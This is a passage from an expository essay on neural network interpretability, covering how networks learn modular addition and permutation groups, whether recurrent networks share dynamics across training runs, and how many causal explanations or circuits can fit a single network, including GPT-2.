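They originally expected networks to learn the ordinary theorem, with exact cosets, whenever n had suitable factors. But a network often learned only one frequency that gave exact cosets and several that did not, and the units for both kinds of frequency looked much the same.

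A feed-forward network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding does not fit the prediction about the number of frequencies, because it learns all of them, roughly n/2. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock does not arise in practice. Their team overlaps heavily with the previous one, so this is not independent support. They studied all the first-layer units of one frequency together. If each of these units responds most strongly when a and b are equal (in their terms, has the same phase for both), the group's input depends only on the midpoint of the points for a and b. These midpoints fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases for a and b are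 unrelated, the group's input keeps the two points separate and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock would require a circle at this stage, which neither case produces.

They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, a clock and a pizza, and found the disc in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. They then trained 703 networks for each of four designs. In both transformer designs, the phases for a and b were usually close to equal. A feed-forward network that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus instead.

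The clock algorithm requires attention to do all of the multiplication, and these findings make that unlikely in a normal transformer. But they don't show that the two transformer designs work identically. A few units in the normal-attention networks also responded to the sum a + b, so attention was doing some of the multiplication. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity, neither it nor distance irrelevance always distinguished the two designs, although their own table describes the difference in gradient symmetricity as very strong. The formula for the final scores is less controversial than how the networks compute it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still gives trigonometric identities as the algorithm that these networks learn.

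### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining its members and a way to undo each one. Another is S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other. The order matters, since swapping the first and second objects and then the second and third gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order.

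Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for every finite group. It relies on what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every member a, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). (This is unrelated to representation in the sense of what an activation vector stands for.) The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

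$$\text{score}(c)=\operatorname{tr}\,\rho(ab\,c^{-1}),$$

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when ρ(abc⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which is the case for the right answer. In modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c). The circle algorithm is therefore a special case, and choosing a frequency means choosing a representation.

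Chughtai and colleagues used this to distinguish two versions of universality. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, the networks all follow the same principles, but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. The two networks that add modulo 7 with different frequencies would fit the weak version and contradict the strong one.

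Chughtai and colleagues trained feed-forward networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used their algorithm. But the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Over 50 seeds on S₅, the most common were the one-dimensional "sign" representation and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Other networks learned other four-dimensional or five-dimensional representations, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn simpler, lower-dimensional representations, but found only a rough tendency to do so. They took the results as good evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

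Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup for S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They noticed that almost every hidden unit received only a few distinct values from each input, and that each value corresponded to a coset of some subgroup. (A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, and its cosets are equal-sized sets that together cover the whole group.)

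The simplest case depends on whether a permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to build. One unit activated only when the left permutation was even and the right one was odd, which makes their product odd. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two units that distinguished even from odd permutations.

Other units test where the product moves a particular object. For example, doing permutation σ and then permutation τ moves the object in place 5 to place 1 exactly when σ moves it to some place j and τ moves whatever is in place j to place 1. One unit receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from σ, depending on which j σ moves the object in place 5 to. It receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from τ, depending on which j τ moves to place 1. The two numbers cancel only if both permutations have the same j. If the sum is positive, the unit comes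 on, and the network can rule out any answer that moves the object in place 5 to place 1. A second unit with the opposite signs covers the negative sums. There are 25 combinations of starting place and final place, and together the results of these tests identify the product.

This is different from multiplying matrices, but much of the same evidence supports both accounts. The numbers that τ contributes depend only on which place it moves to place 1, and they average to zero over the group, so they can be written as weighted sums of the entries of the standard representation's matrices. The sign representation gives whether a permutation is even or odd. A network built entirely from these units would therefore have embeddings in the same subspaces that Chughtai and colleagues found, and removing those subspaces would destroy its performance too.

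The hidden units should be more informative, because they multiply matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' account and test for coset membership in Stander and colleagues' account. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the matrix entries for a explained 39.6% of the variance of the "standard" units, those for b explained 37.1%, and those for the product ab explained only 11.3%. Removing the product terms ruined performance, while removing the others had no effect, so the network clearly uses information about the product. But a unit that adds one number from each permutation and sets negative sums to zero would also carry some information about the product, mixed with more about a and b separately. I think these figures fit Stander and colleagues' account at least as well as the original one.

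Wilson Wu and colleagues attempted to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). McCracken and colleagues favored the coset account. They conjectured that networks trained on any group will use approximate cosets, which include exact ones. They had tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations, so the conjecture remains untested on many other groups.

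Stander and colleagues concluded from the disagreement that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even for a small network with a fully understood task. Two teams had studied the same kind of network, and each had interventions that seemed to confirm its own account.

### When is a more abstract description a discovery?

Networks A and B share an algorithm if we describe it as making two tests and combining the results. But that description fits any network with two threshold units in its hidden layer, even one that gets XOR wrong, because it describes how the network is built rather than what it learned.

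A shared description is informative if a network could have solved the task without matching that description. The sum of cosines meets this condition. A network could in principle store the answers to all 12,769 sums in a table, without using circles. It could also use circles but score the answers differently, as the pizza algorithm does.

The condition for an approximate coset is weaker, because McCracken and colleagues' definition allows a run of neighbours of almost any length. A unit whose response to each number follows a cosine is bound to be positive on such a run, so their theorem that first-layer units activate on approximate cosets is mostly a consequence of assuming simple neurons. Three other results could have turned out differently, so they are real discoveries about the networks: the units are close to simple neurons in many networks, the number of frequencies grows like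 log n, and exact cosets are favoured when n has factors. But the first two can be stated without mentioning the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connected points, which remains the same algorithm when programmers implement it with different data structures. The comparison works less well if clocks exist as Zhong and colleagues described them. Two implementations of breadth-first search can visit the points in the same order, so their intermediate results match at that level. But a clock's intermediate result is a point on the circle at the angle of a + b, while a pizza's is a midpoint whose distance from the centre depends on a − b. If an algorithm is a sequence of intermediate results, clocks and pizzas are different algorithms, and the approximate theorem describes a family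 that contains both.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues loosen the standard in another way, by suggesting that universality may mean that networks recover either one shared shape or a linear projection of it. The disc is a projection of the torus, but so is a single point, and a network that mapped every pair to the same point could not add. Their finding that first-layer units form either this disc or this torus is much more informative, because it rules out most of the shapes that a projection could produce.

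With the template, we know to look for circles, a few frequencies and scores made of cosines in a newly trained network. But to predict which sums the network will get wrong if we damage it, we need to know its frequencies and whether it uses the clock or the pizza procedure. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in their networks, the pizza networks' accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the clock networks' accuracy did not depend on the difference.

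Saying which properties are fixed and which can vary is therefore more useful than saying only that two networks "share an algorithm". For the networks with a few circles, the cosine form is fixed, and n roughly determines the number of frequencies. The particular frequencies can vary, and the relation between the phases for a and b depends on the architecture. Chughtai and colleagues similarly suggested that there may be a "periodic table" of features, and that each network uses its own selection from it.

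These tasks are unusually well suited to finding shared algorithms because mathematicians had already worked out the structure of the groups, so researchers knew which cosines, matrices or cosets to look for. Recent work has added more tasks, but often still on groups. For example, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) adds tasks on S₅ such as computing aba⁻¹ or a⁻¹b⁻¹ab from a and b.

Outside arithmetic and group theory, the evidence usually concerns parts of a network. A 2020 study by Chris Olah and others, cited by Chughtai and colleagues, found that many image networks have units in their early layers that detect curves, and that similar circuits compute them. This supports universality for one feature and the steps that compute it, but doesn't establish that the networks later use the curves in the same way. Researchers also have no formula for recognising a dog that they could fit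 to the final scores, as they did for addition.

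## Can the shared structure be a pattern of change over time?

The networks that add modulo p receive both numbers at once, whereas a recurrent network receives its input step by step. Its hidden units feed their activities back into the same layer, so each activation vector depends on the one before. Elman's word-prediction network worked this way, so earlier words could affect its prediction of the next one. In recurrent networks, researchers can compare how the activation vector moves through state space as well as where it lies. For some tasks, but not others, networks with different weights and geometries share much the same pattern of movement.

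### Fixed points and a one-bit memory

A single recurrent unit can remember whether the last large input pulse was positive or negative. If h is the unit's activity and u is the input, the next activity is

$$h'=\tanh(2h+u),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A fixed point is a state that this rule leaves unchanged. With no input there are three, at about +0.96, −0.96 and 0.

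The fixed points differ in stability. When the activity is slightly away from a fixed point h*, one step multiplies the gap by about 2(1 − h*²). At 0 this factor is 2, so the gap doubles at every step and the fixed point is unstable. At ±0.96 the factor is about 0.17, so the gap shrinks to about a sixth at every step and both fixed points are stable. The two stable points are attractors. Without further input, every positive activity ends up at +0.96 and every negative one at −0.96.

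If the activity is at −0.96 and a pulse of 3 arrives, the activity jumps to 0.80 and then rises through 0.92 and 0.95 to 0.96, where it stays. A pulse of 1 lifts it only to −0.72, and it then falls back to −0.96, so the unit stores only large pulses.

A network with two units can do the same job:

$$h_1'=\tanh(h_1-h_2+u),\qquad h_2'=\tanh(h_2-h_1-u).$$

The two-unit network has four recurrent weights of 1 or −1 instead of a single weight of 2, and its state space is a plane instead of a line. But from the first step on, h₂ equals −h₁, so h₁ follows the same rule as the single unit. The stable points are at (0.96, −0.96) and (−0.96, 0.96), with an unstable point between them at (0, 0).

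These two networks are nearly relabelled versions of each other, since the second unit is a mirror image of the first. But the arrangement of fixed points also stays the same under some changes that no relabelling could produce. If the single unit's weight is 3, the stable points move to ±0.995, but there are still two of them with an unstable point between. If the weight is instead 0.5, the only fixed point is a stable one at 0, so the effect of every pulse soon fades.

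A network can also store one bit without this arrangement. With a weight of −2, the activity alternates between +0.96 and −0.96, and the only fixed point is the unstable one at 0. If the task requires an answer only after an even number of further steps, the alternating unit always answers correctly. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) describes a similar case in linear recurrent networks, where a hidden state that reverses its sign at every step can also be a solution when training uses only the final output.

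### One arrangement in thousands of networks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested how much such arrangements vary between trained networks. They used three tasks:

- In the three-bit flip-flop, each of three inputs is usually 0 but occasionally +1 or −1. Each of three outputs must hold the last non-zero value of its own input.
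- In the sine-wave task, a constant input sets the frequency of the wave that the network has to produce.
- In context-dependent integration, a cue selects one of two noisy inputs, and the network must report that input's running total.

They trained four architectures: a plain ("vanilla") recurrent network and three with gates, which control how much of the old state carries over to the next step. They combined each with two activation functions, three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of regularisation, giving 96 configurations. With 30 seeds per configuration, this made 2,880 networks per task, except that one family of configurations was excluded from the sine wave task because it failed to learn it.

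Representational geometry varied systematically with architecture and activation function. On the integration task, a trained network's geometry could be more similar to an untrained network's than to that of a trained network with the other activation function.

To find the fixed points, Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the input constant and searched numerically for states that hardly changed from one step to the next. A typical flip-flop network had eight stable points, one for each combination of three bits, roughly at the corners of a cube. The unstable points between them had one, two or three directions along which the activity moves away. Three separate copies of the one-unit memory would have the same kinds of points, 27 in all: eight stable corners, 12 points on the edges with one unstable direction, six on the faces with two, and one in the centre with three.

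Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where the activity went. From this they built a graph for each network, with fixed points as nodes and links weighted by the probability of moving between them. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

In the sine-wave networks, each input frequency had one fixed point, in the middle of a loop of activity. Near this point, the activity spiralled slowly outwards, rotating at close to the required frequency. In the integration networks, nearly fixed points formed a line, and the activity's position along the line stored the running total.

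The agreement was incomplete. On the integration task, the arrangement of fixed points varied with the activation function, and the gated networks spread the running total over more directions of state space than the plain ones. The method can compare only networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so for the flip-flop task the researchers discarded the networks that didn't have the usual number, fewer than 10% of the total. Those networks were the most likely to have a different arrangement, so the result somewhat overstates the agreement. Maheswaranathan and colleagues described their findings as "hints of universality".

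### One task, several kinds of movement

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety on other tasks. They started with a network of two units and four weights, whose state had to go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by time 10. Training it from 10,000 random starts produced qualitatively different solutions. In one, the state settled at a stable point near the target. In another, it kept circling a loop that passed near the target. In a third, it passed through the target at time 10 and then faded to zero. All three were correct because the task did not specify what should happen after time 10.

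They then trained 400 plain networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three larger tasks. In interval reproduction, a "Ready" pulse is followed 20 to 50 steps later by a "Set" pulse, and the network must produce a "Go" pulse after the same interval. One network's activity followed a single path towards the Go pulse in both waiting periods, and the Set pulse moved it to another point on that path. This network produced Go without waiting for Set when Set came too late. Another network's activity followed an almost circular path while waiting for Set and moved to a different region of state space afterwards. It could keep circling if Set didn't come.

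Turner and colleagues summarised each network's movement as a graph. Each node was a region of state space with a particular output and similar possible pasts and futures, and the links showed how the network moved between regions with and without each kind of pulse. Four types of graph covered 93% of the 400 interval-reproduction networks. Networks of two of these types behaved similarly on the trained intervals and differed mainly in what they did after the Go pulse, so the number of types depends on whether behaviour outside the task counts.

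In another task, delayed discrimination, the network has to compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks stored the first pulse's size by keeping their state at a nearly fixed point, and others by moving their state around a repeating loop. Both kinds did well in training, even though the second pulse could arrive when the state was anywhere on the loop. A network can therefore remember something while its state keeps changing.

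Turner and colleagues also tried context-dependent integration and found only differences of degree, which agrees with the earlier study. They conjectured that the tasks matter because those in the earlier study require an informative output at every step, whereas theirs require one only at the end. This could make a difference for the alternating one-bit memory, which can give the right answer on every second step but, with a fixed linear readout, gives an output with the wrong sign in between.

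Architecture also affected which solutions appeared. In interval reproduction, the most common solution type in one kind of gated network never occurred in the 400 plain networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for one task and loss function, although one group of units stayed relatively independent in most runs. It recommends checking several training runs before treating a mechanism as typical.

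### What makes the networks more alike?

Huang, Singh and colleagues, mainly at Harvard, systematically varied training conditions in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024). "Solution degeneracy" is their term for multiplicity across networks. They trained 3,400 networks, 50 for each of 68 conditions, on the flip-flop, sine-wave and delayed-discrimination tasks and on path integration, which requires a network to track its position from its speed and direction. They trained each network until its error fell below a threshold set for its task, so the networks they compared performed about equally well.

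They measured the differences between networks in three ways. To measure differences in behaviour, they doubled the delay in delayed discrimination, or the length of the whole trial in the other tasks, and took the standard deviation of the errors across networks.

For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts its next state from its recent states. If A_x and A_y are the matrices of two such rules, the distance between them is

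$$d_{\text{dynamics}}=\min_C\lVert A_x-CA_yC^{-1}\rVert_F,$$

where C can be any rotation or reflection. For weights, they used the distance between the two recurrent weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, after the best reordering P of the units:

$$d_{\text{weights}}=\min_P\lVert W_1-P^{\top}W_2P\rVert_F.$$

Both distances are averages over all pairs of networks in a condition.

The one-bit memories show how networks can be close on one measure and far apart on the other. If we add an idle second unit to the single-unit memory, the recurrent weights of the two networks are

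$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The distance between the two matrices is 2 however we order the units. But near the unstable point, each matrix also gives a linear rule for how the state changes at each step. Rotating one matrix by 45 degrees gives the other, so the distance between the two rules is zero.

Huang and colleagues varied task difficulty, the strength of feature learning, the number of units and structural regularisation. They made tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, and in delayed discrimination also by lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. The strength of feature learning is how far training reshapes a network's features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Structural regularisation is a penalty that favours either few non-zero weights or a recurrent weight matrix built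 from few independent directions.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Structural regularisation | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The differences in dynamics are unlikely to be measurement noise. When Huang and colleagues split one network's activity into two halves, the distances between the halves were on average about a tenth of those between networks. The trends for dynamics and weights also held when they trained networks to predict a chaotic system. They repeated the task-difficulty experiment with gated networks on the sine-wave task and got the same result. In one exception, the widest flip-flop networks became less alike in their dynamics when the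 training set-up did not hold the strength of feature learning constant.

Harder tasks may make the dynamics more alike because fewer solutions can meet stricter demands, an idea that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had proposed and called the contravariance principle. Huang and colleagues interpret their results as support for it. They also suggest that harder tasks require more feature learning, which moves the weights further from their different random starts. That would explain why the weights spread out. Their result on network size gives another possible reason for the variety that Turner and colleagues found, since Turner's networks were smaller than any in the 2019 study.

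The weight results depend partly on the size of the weights. Doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them without making them proportionally less alike. Feature learning changes the weights more, while both regularisation penalties tend to shrink them, so size alone could produce some of the pattern in the table. For networks of different widths, Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of weights. That score falls as the networks grow, even for two unrelated random matrices. With four times as many units, it would drop to between a half and an eighth of its original value, depending on how the weights are scaled.

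An average distance between networks can also hide separate types of network. If half the networks used stable points and half used loops, the average could be the same as if they all used loosely similar versions of one mechanism. Huang and colleagues left tasks with several qualitatively different solutions for future work.

Feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but their behaviour on longer trials more varied. On three of the four tasks, it raised both the average error on these trials and the spread of errors, which suggests that the networks had fitted the training trials too closely. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) conclude that similar internal dynamics don't guarantee similar behaviour under new conditions.

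### Does the task or the training choose the dynamics?

Separately trained networks may share an arrangement of fixed points because the task requires it or because the training method favours it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tested this by training networks one after another and penalising activity that could be linearly predicted from the earlier networks. On every task in the study, the new networks worked without fixed-point attractors and usually stored information in activity that kept changing. Some did better than ordinary networks on difficult tests outside the training range. So ordinary training can favour stable fixed points even when a task doesn't require them.

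In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a task simple enough to show where such a preference could come from. A linear network receives a number as a brief pulse and must output the same number after a delay τ. Its output at other times doesn't matter.

One solution holds the number in a single direction of state space, where it hardly decays. For delays above a certain length, this is close to the solution with the smallest weights. Another solution passes the number along a chain of N directions, amplifying it on the way so that it reaches the output at the right time. It has much larger weights but far less total activity. If the size of the readout weights is fixed, the total activity is at least τ/N, and a chain can come within a factor of about π of that limit.

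Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent (the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error) leads to a solution like the first when training starts from small weights. A hundred networks trained this way from different random seeds could therefore all produce persistent activity, even though a quite different solution would also work. Their agreement would help us predict what another network trained the same way would do, but it would be weaker evidence about a brain, which may have different constraints.

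Noise is one such constraint. Qian and Pehlevan found that the solutions with the least activity were also the most sensitive to noise, because a network that amplifies its signal can amplify noise too. Vastola and Rajan (2026) argue in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* that noise inside a network can strongly reduce the number of equally good solutions. Training with different amounts of noise could therefore lead to different dynamics on the same task.

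### Explanation without symbols

In *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation* (1991), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that points and paths in state space can explain what a network does. He contrasted this with what John Haugeland had called systematic explanation, which shows how a system's parts work together, as when a mechanic explains a car engine by its carburettor and cylinders. Haugeland thought that symbolic cognitive science relied on such explanations. A dynamical explanation of the engine would instead describe how quantities such as temperature and revolutions per minute affect one another. Unlike the carburettor, these quantities are not parts of the engine.

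Van Gelder thought that dynamical explanation suits neural networks because they have so many similar parts. It can also succeed without anyone writing out the full equations. We can explain why a network settled at a particular point by saying that it started in that point's basin of attraction, the set of states from which the activity ends up there. For example, the one-bit memory keeps a positive value after a stray pulse of −1 because the pulse only moves the activity from 0.96 to 0.72, which is still in the same basin. This explanation does not involve symbols, and it applies equally to the two-unit version. For van Gelder, the overall structure of change is what matters, regardless of what is changing.

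However, such an account may leave out what the states represent. The same two stable points could store whether the last pulse was positive, whether a noun was plural or whether a light is on. The basin explains why the state persists. To explain why the network's answer is *correct*, we also need to know that the positive state stands for a positive pulse. Shea's requirement that an explanation cover success on new inputs raises the same issue.

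Van Gelder could include the inputs and outputs in the dynamics. A positive pulse drives the unit to +0.96, which produces a positive output, and for the flip-flop this may be all we need to know. It is less clear that this is enough for language. When van Gelder explains how Elman's network predicts the next word, he says that the structure of the preceding words was "encoded in the activation trajectory". This is a claim about what the trajectory represents, and its shape alone would not establish that claim.

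Maheswaranathan and colleagues also used more than the pattern of movement to compare fixed points. They matched the points across flip-flop networks by their outputs, much as Laakso and Cottrell had labelled points by their inputs. The result is a graph with eight stable states and definite transitions between them, close to the discrete machines that other researchers have extracted from recurrent networks. In context-dependent integration, the running total can lie anywhere along a line, so there is no equally natural list of separate states.

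## How many explanations fit a single network?

When researchers say that a recurrent network stores three bits, or that a network adds numbers by combining angles, they are describing its activity with a simpler model. They can test this description by altering the activity and checking whether the output changes as the simpler model predicts. Many different models often pass this test for the same small network, and researchers have found many different circuits for the same behaviour in language models. Some of these explanations conflict, while others differ only in detail or pass because the test is weak.

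### Swapping internal states

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a source and a base. Researchers run the network on the source and record the activity of some of its units. They then run it on the base, but set those units to the recorded values and let the network compute the rest as normal. They make the same swap in the simpler model, on the variable that the units supposedly carry. If the network and the simpler model give the same output for every swap, the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the network.

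The standard score is the share of swaps for which they agree. For a group of units H, a variable V and m possible inputs, Méloux and colleagues define it as

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{H\leftarrow s}(b)=M_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

N is the network's output for base b when H is set to its activity from source s, and M is the simpler model's output after the matching swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. When there are many inputs, researchers estimate the score from a random sample of pairs.

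Network A shows how much depends on the choice of swap. We can read its hidden layer in two ways:

- **Two variables.** One variable is OR and the other is AND, and the answer is yes when OR is on and AND is off.
- **One variable.** The layer stores how many inputs are on, and the answer is yes when the count is 1.

Copying the whole hidden layer from the source always makes the network give the source's answer. Copying the count in the one-variable model, or both variables in the two-variable model, has the same effect. Both models therefore correctly predict the network's answer for all 16 swaps.

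If we now copy only the OR unit's value from a run on 11 into a run on 00, OR is on and AND is off, so the network outputs yes, as the two-variable reading predicts. The count reading doesn't cover this case, because it assigns the count to the two units together. If we assign the count to the OR unit alone, the count should become 2 and the answer should be no. That version predicts 11 of the 16 swaps correctly, as does the version that assigns the count to the AND unit. The count reading, though not false, is too coarse to predict the effect of changing a single unit.

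Swaps can also distinguish models that agree on every ordinary input. For example, the proposal that A outputs yes whenever OR and AND differ fits the whole truth table, because AND is never on without OR. But copying the OR unit from 00 into a run on 11 leaves AND on and OR off, and the network outputs no where the proposal predicts yes. Only one of the 16 swaps of the OR unit reveals the error, so the wrong model scores 94%, and a small random sample of swaps could easily miss it.

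Whole-layer swaps barely test a network's internals. Network B passes all 16 swaps under the count reading, even though its hidden state is the same for inputs 00 and 11 and so doesn't encode whether the count is 0 or 2.

### Counting the explanations in small networks

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They called such an explanation identifiable, borrowing the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute. Others start with a candidate algorithm and then look for places in the network that carry its variables. Each approach has two steps, either of which could give more than one answer, and in their small XOR network all four steps did.

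| What might be unique | What the search found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 on average, 45,543 in all |
| The algorithm | perfect scores for both candidates tested |
| The place where the algorithm runs | 159 placements with perfect scores, over the two algorithms |

An interpretation here assigns a logic gate, such as AND or NOR, to each unit in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on a range of logic gates and varied the width of their two hidden layers. As the width increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations,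 but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but its last few layers alone, with three units each, contained 3,209 circuits that performed those layers' part of the task perfectly.

The largest of these numbers overstate the disagreement. One circuit in a second XOR network has 24 listed interpretations. In some of them, a unit computes "either input is on", and in others the same unit computes "the first input is on". Its first input is a NAND unit, which is off only for 11, and its second is a NOR unit, which is on only for 00. The two descriptions would give different results only if NOR were on while NAND was off, which never happens when the network runs normally. The two readings of network A that fit the same truth table also differ only in a state that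 never occurs, and the same is probably true of many of the other interpretations.

One algorithm may also have several compatible placements in a network. If a unit in the first layer passes its value to a unit in the second, both units carry that value, and a swap at either one can have the predicted effect.

The choice between algorithms is harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 XOR formulas of a certain depth in the second XOR network. The test ruled out most of them, but four had placements with perfect scores.

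They describe several ways to respond. One is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it, without requiring it to be the only one. Another is to prefer the sparsest circuit, though in their experiments sparsity did not single one out, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a quite different explanation. A third is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving anything out, or to pass several kinds of test. It's also possible that no amount of evidence will settle the matter. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

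### When every algorithm fits

The swaps described so far rely on each variable having its own units. But a network may spread a variable over many units, so newer methods first convert a layer's activation vector into new coordinates, swap some of those, and convert back. Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, does the conversion by rotating the state space. It uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until swaps have the effects that the candidate algorithm predicts.

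Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the conversion can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm that solves the task is then a causal abstraction of the network, as long as five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
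3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the conversion can act as a lookup table. Each activation vector belongs to only one input, so the conversion can identify the input and look up the value of every variable in the algorithm. After the swap, it can convert the result back into an activation vector that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct, because the conversion carries out the algorithm.

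Network A breaks the second condition because its hidden state is the same for 01 and 10. As a result, no conversion can find B's algorithm in A. That algorithm uses the variables "x without y" and "y without x", so copying "x without y" into a run on 00 should produce yes if the source is 10 and no if the source is 01. But A's hidden states for these sources are identical, so both swaps must have the same result, whatever coordinates we choose. For the same reason, no conversion can find A's algorithm in B, which has one state for 00 and 11. In a trained network with graded units, however, the states for two such inputs would almost always differ slightly, and an unrestricted conversion could exploit even a tiny difference.

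Sutter and colleagues showed that a conversion of this kind can be learned in practice. In one experiment, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to say whether both pairs were equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. When the conversions were limited to rotations, two candidate algorithms fitted the early layers well and the third layer much less well, which would normally suggest where the network does the computation. With more flexible conversions, both algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the difference between layers disappeared. Even in networks with random weights, the most flexible conversion scored over 80%.

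The next experiment used the indirect object identification task. Given "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", a language model should continue with "Ann". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible conversions, the algorithm fitted *untrained* Pythia models perfectly at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although untrained models cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

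Restricting the conversion to rotations makes the test informative again. In the largest model, the score for rotations rose during training along with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end, while an eight-layer conversion was nearly perfect throughout. But the restriction assumes that variables lie along straight directions in state space, and there is evidence that some don't. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may add something the model lacks. Sutter and colleagues felt their results favoured the linear assumption, but said they could not justify this formally. They call the choice a dilemma, because researchers who assume linearity may miss variables, while those who drop the assumption can find whatever they look for.

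Another check is to test on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible conversion on names that had not appeared in its training, and it scored low. It had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for their order.

### Many circuits in one language model

Nobody can search a language model exhaustively for circuits, but researchers can search repeatedly and compare what they find. A circuit is a set of edges, the connections that carry output between the model's parts, which are attention heads and feed-forward layers. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the usual count. To test a circuit, researchers keep its edges and replace what the others carry, either with zeros or with activity from a different input.

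In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify indirect objects, and penalised each search for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, always scored the right name higher than the wrong one, but shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no unique mechanism for the task, and they found similar pairs of circuits for eight other tasks.

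They explain this by the number of possible circuits. There are more than 10^1,900 ways to choose 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small. If the edges' contributions to the output roughly add up, many quite different sets must have nearly the same total. The answer stays the same as long as that total favours the right name by enough.

Their own results suggest that the circuits are less independent than the small overlap implies. Removing the smaller circuit from the model leaves 1,193 edges of the other circuit and about 30,000 additional edges. Yet the remaining model gets only 46% of the examples right, about as good as guessing between two names. Either the 96 shared edges are important or the additional edges interfere.

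Across 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all 20. If the searches had picked edges at random, we wouldn't expect even one edge to appear in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone were enough to get over 90% of the examples right.

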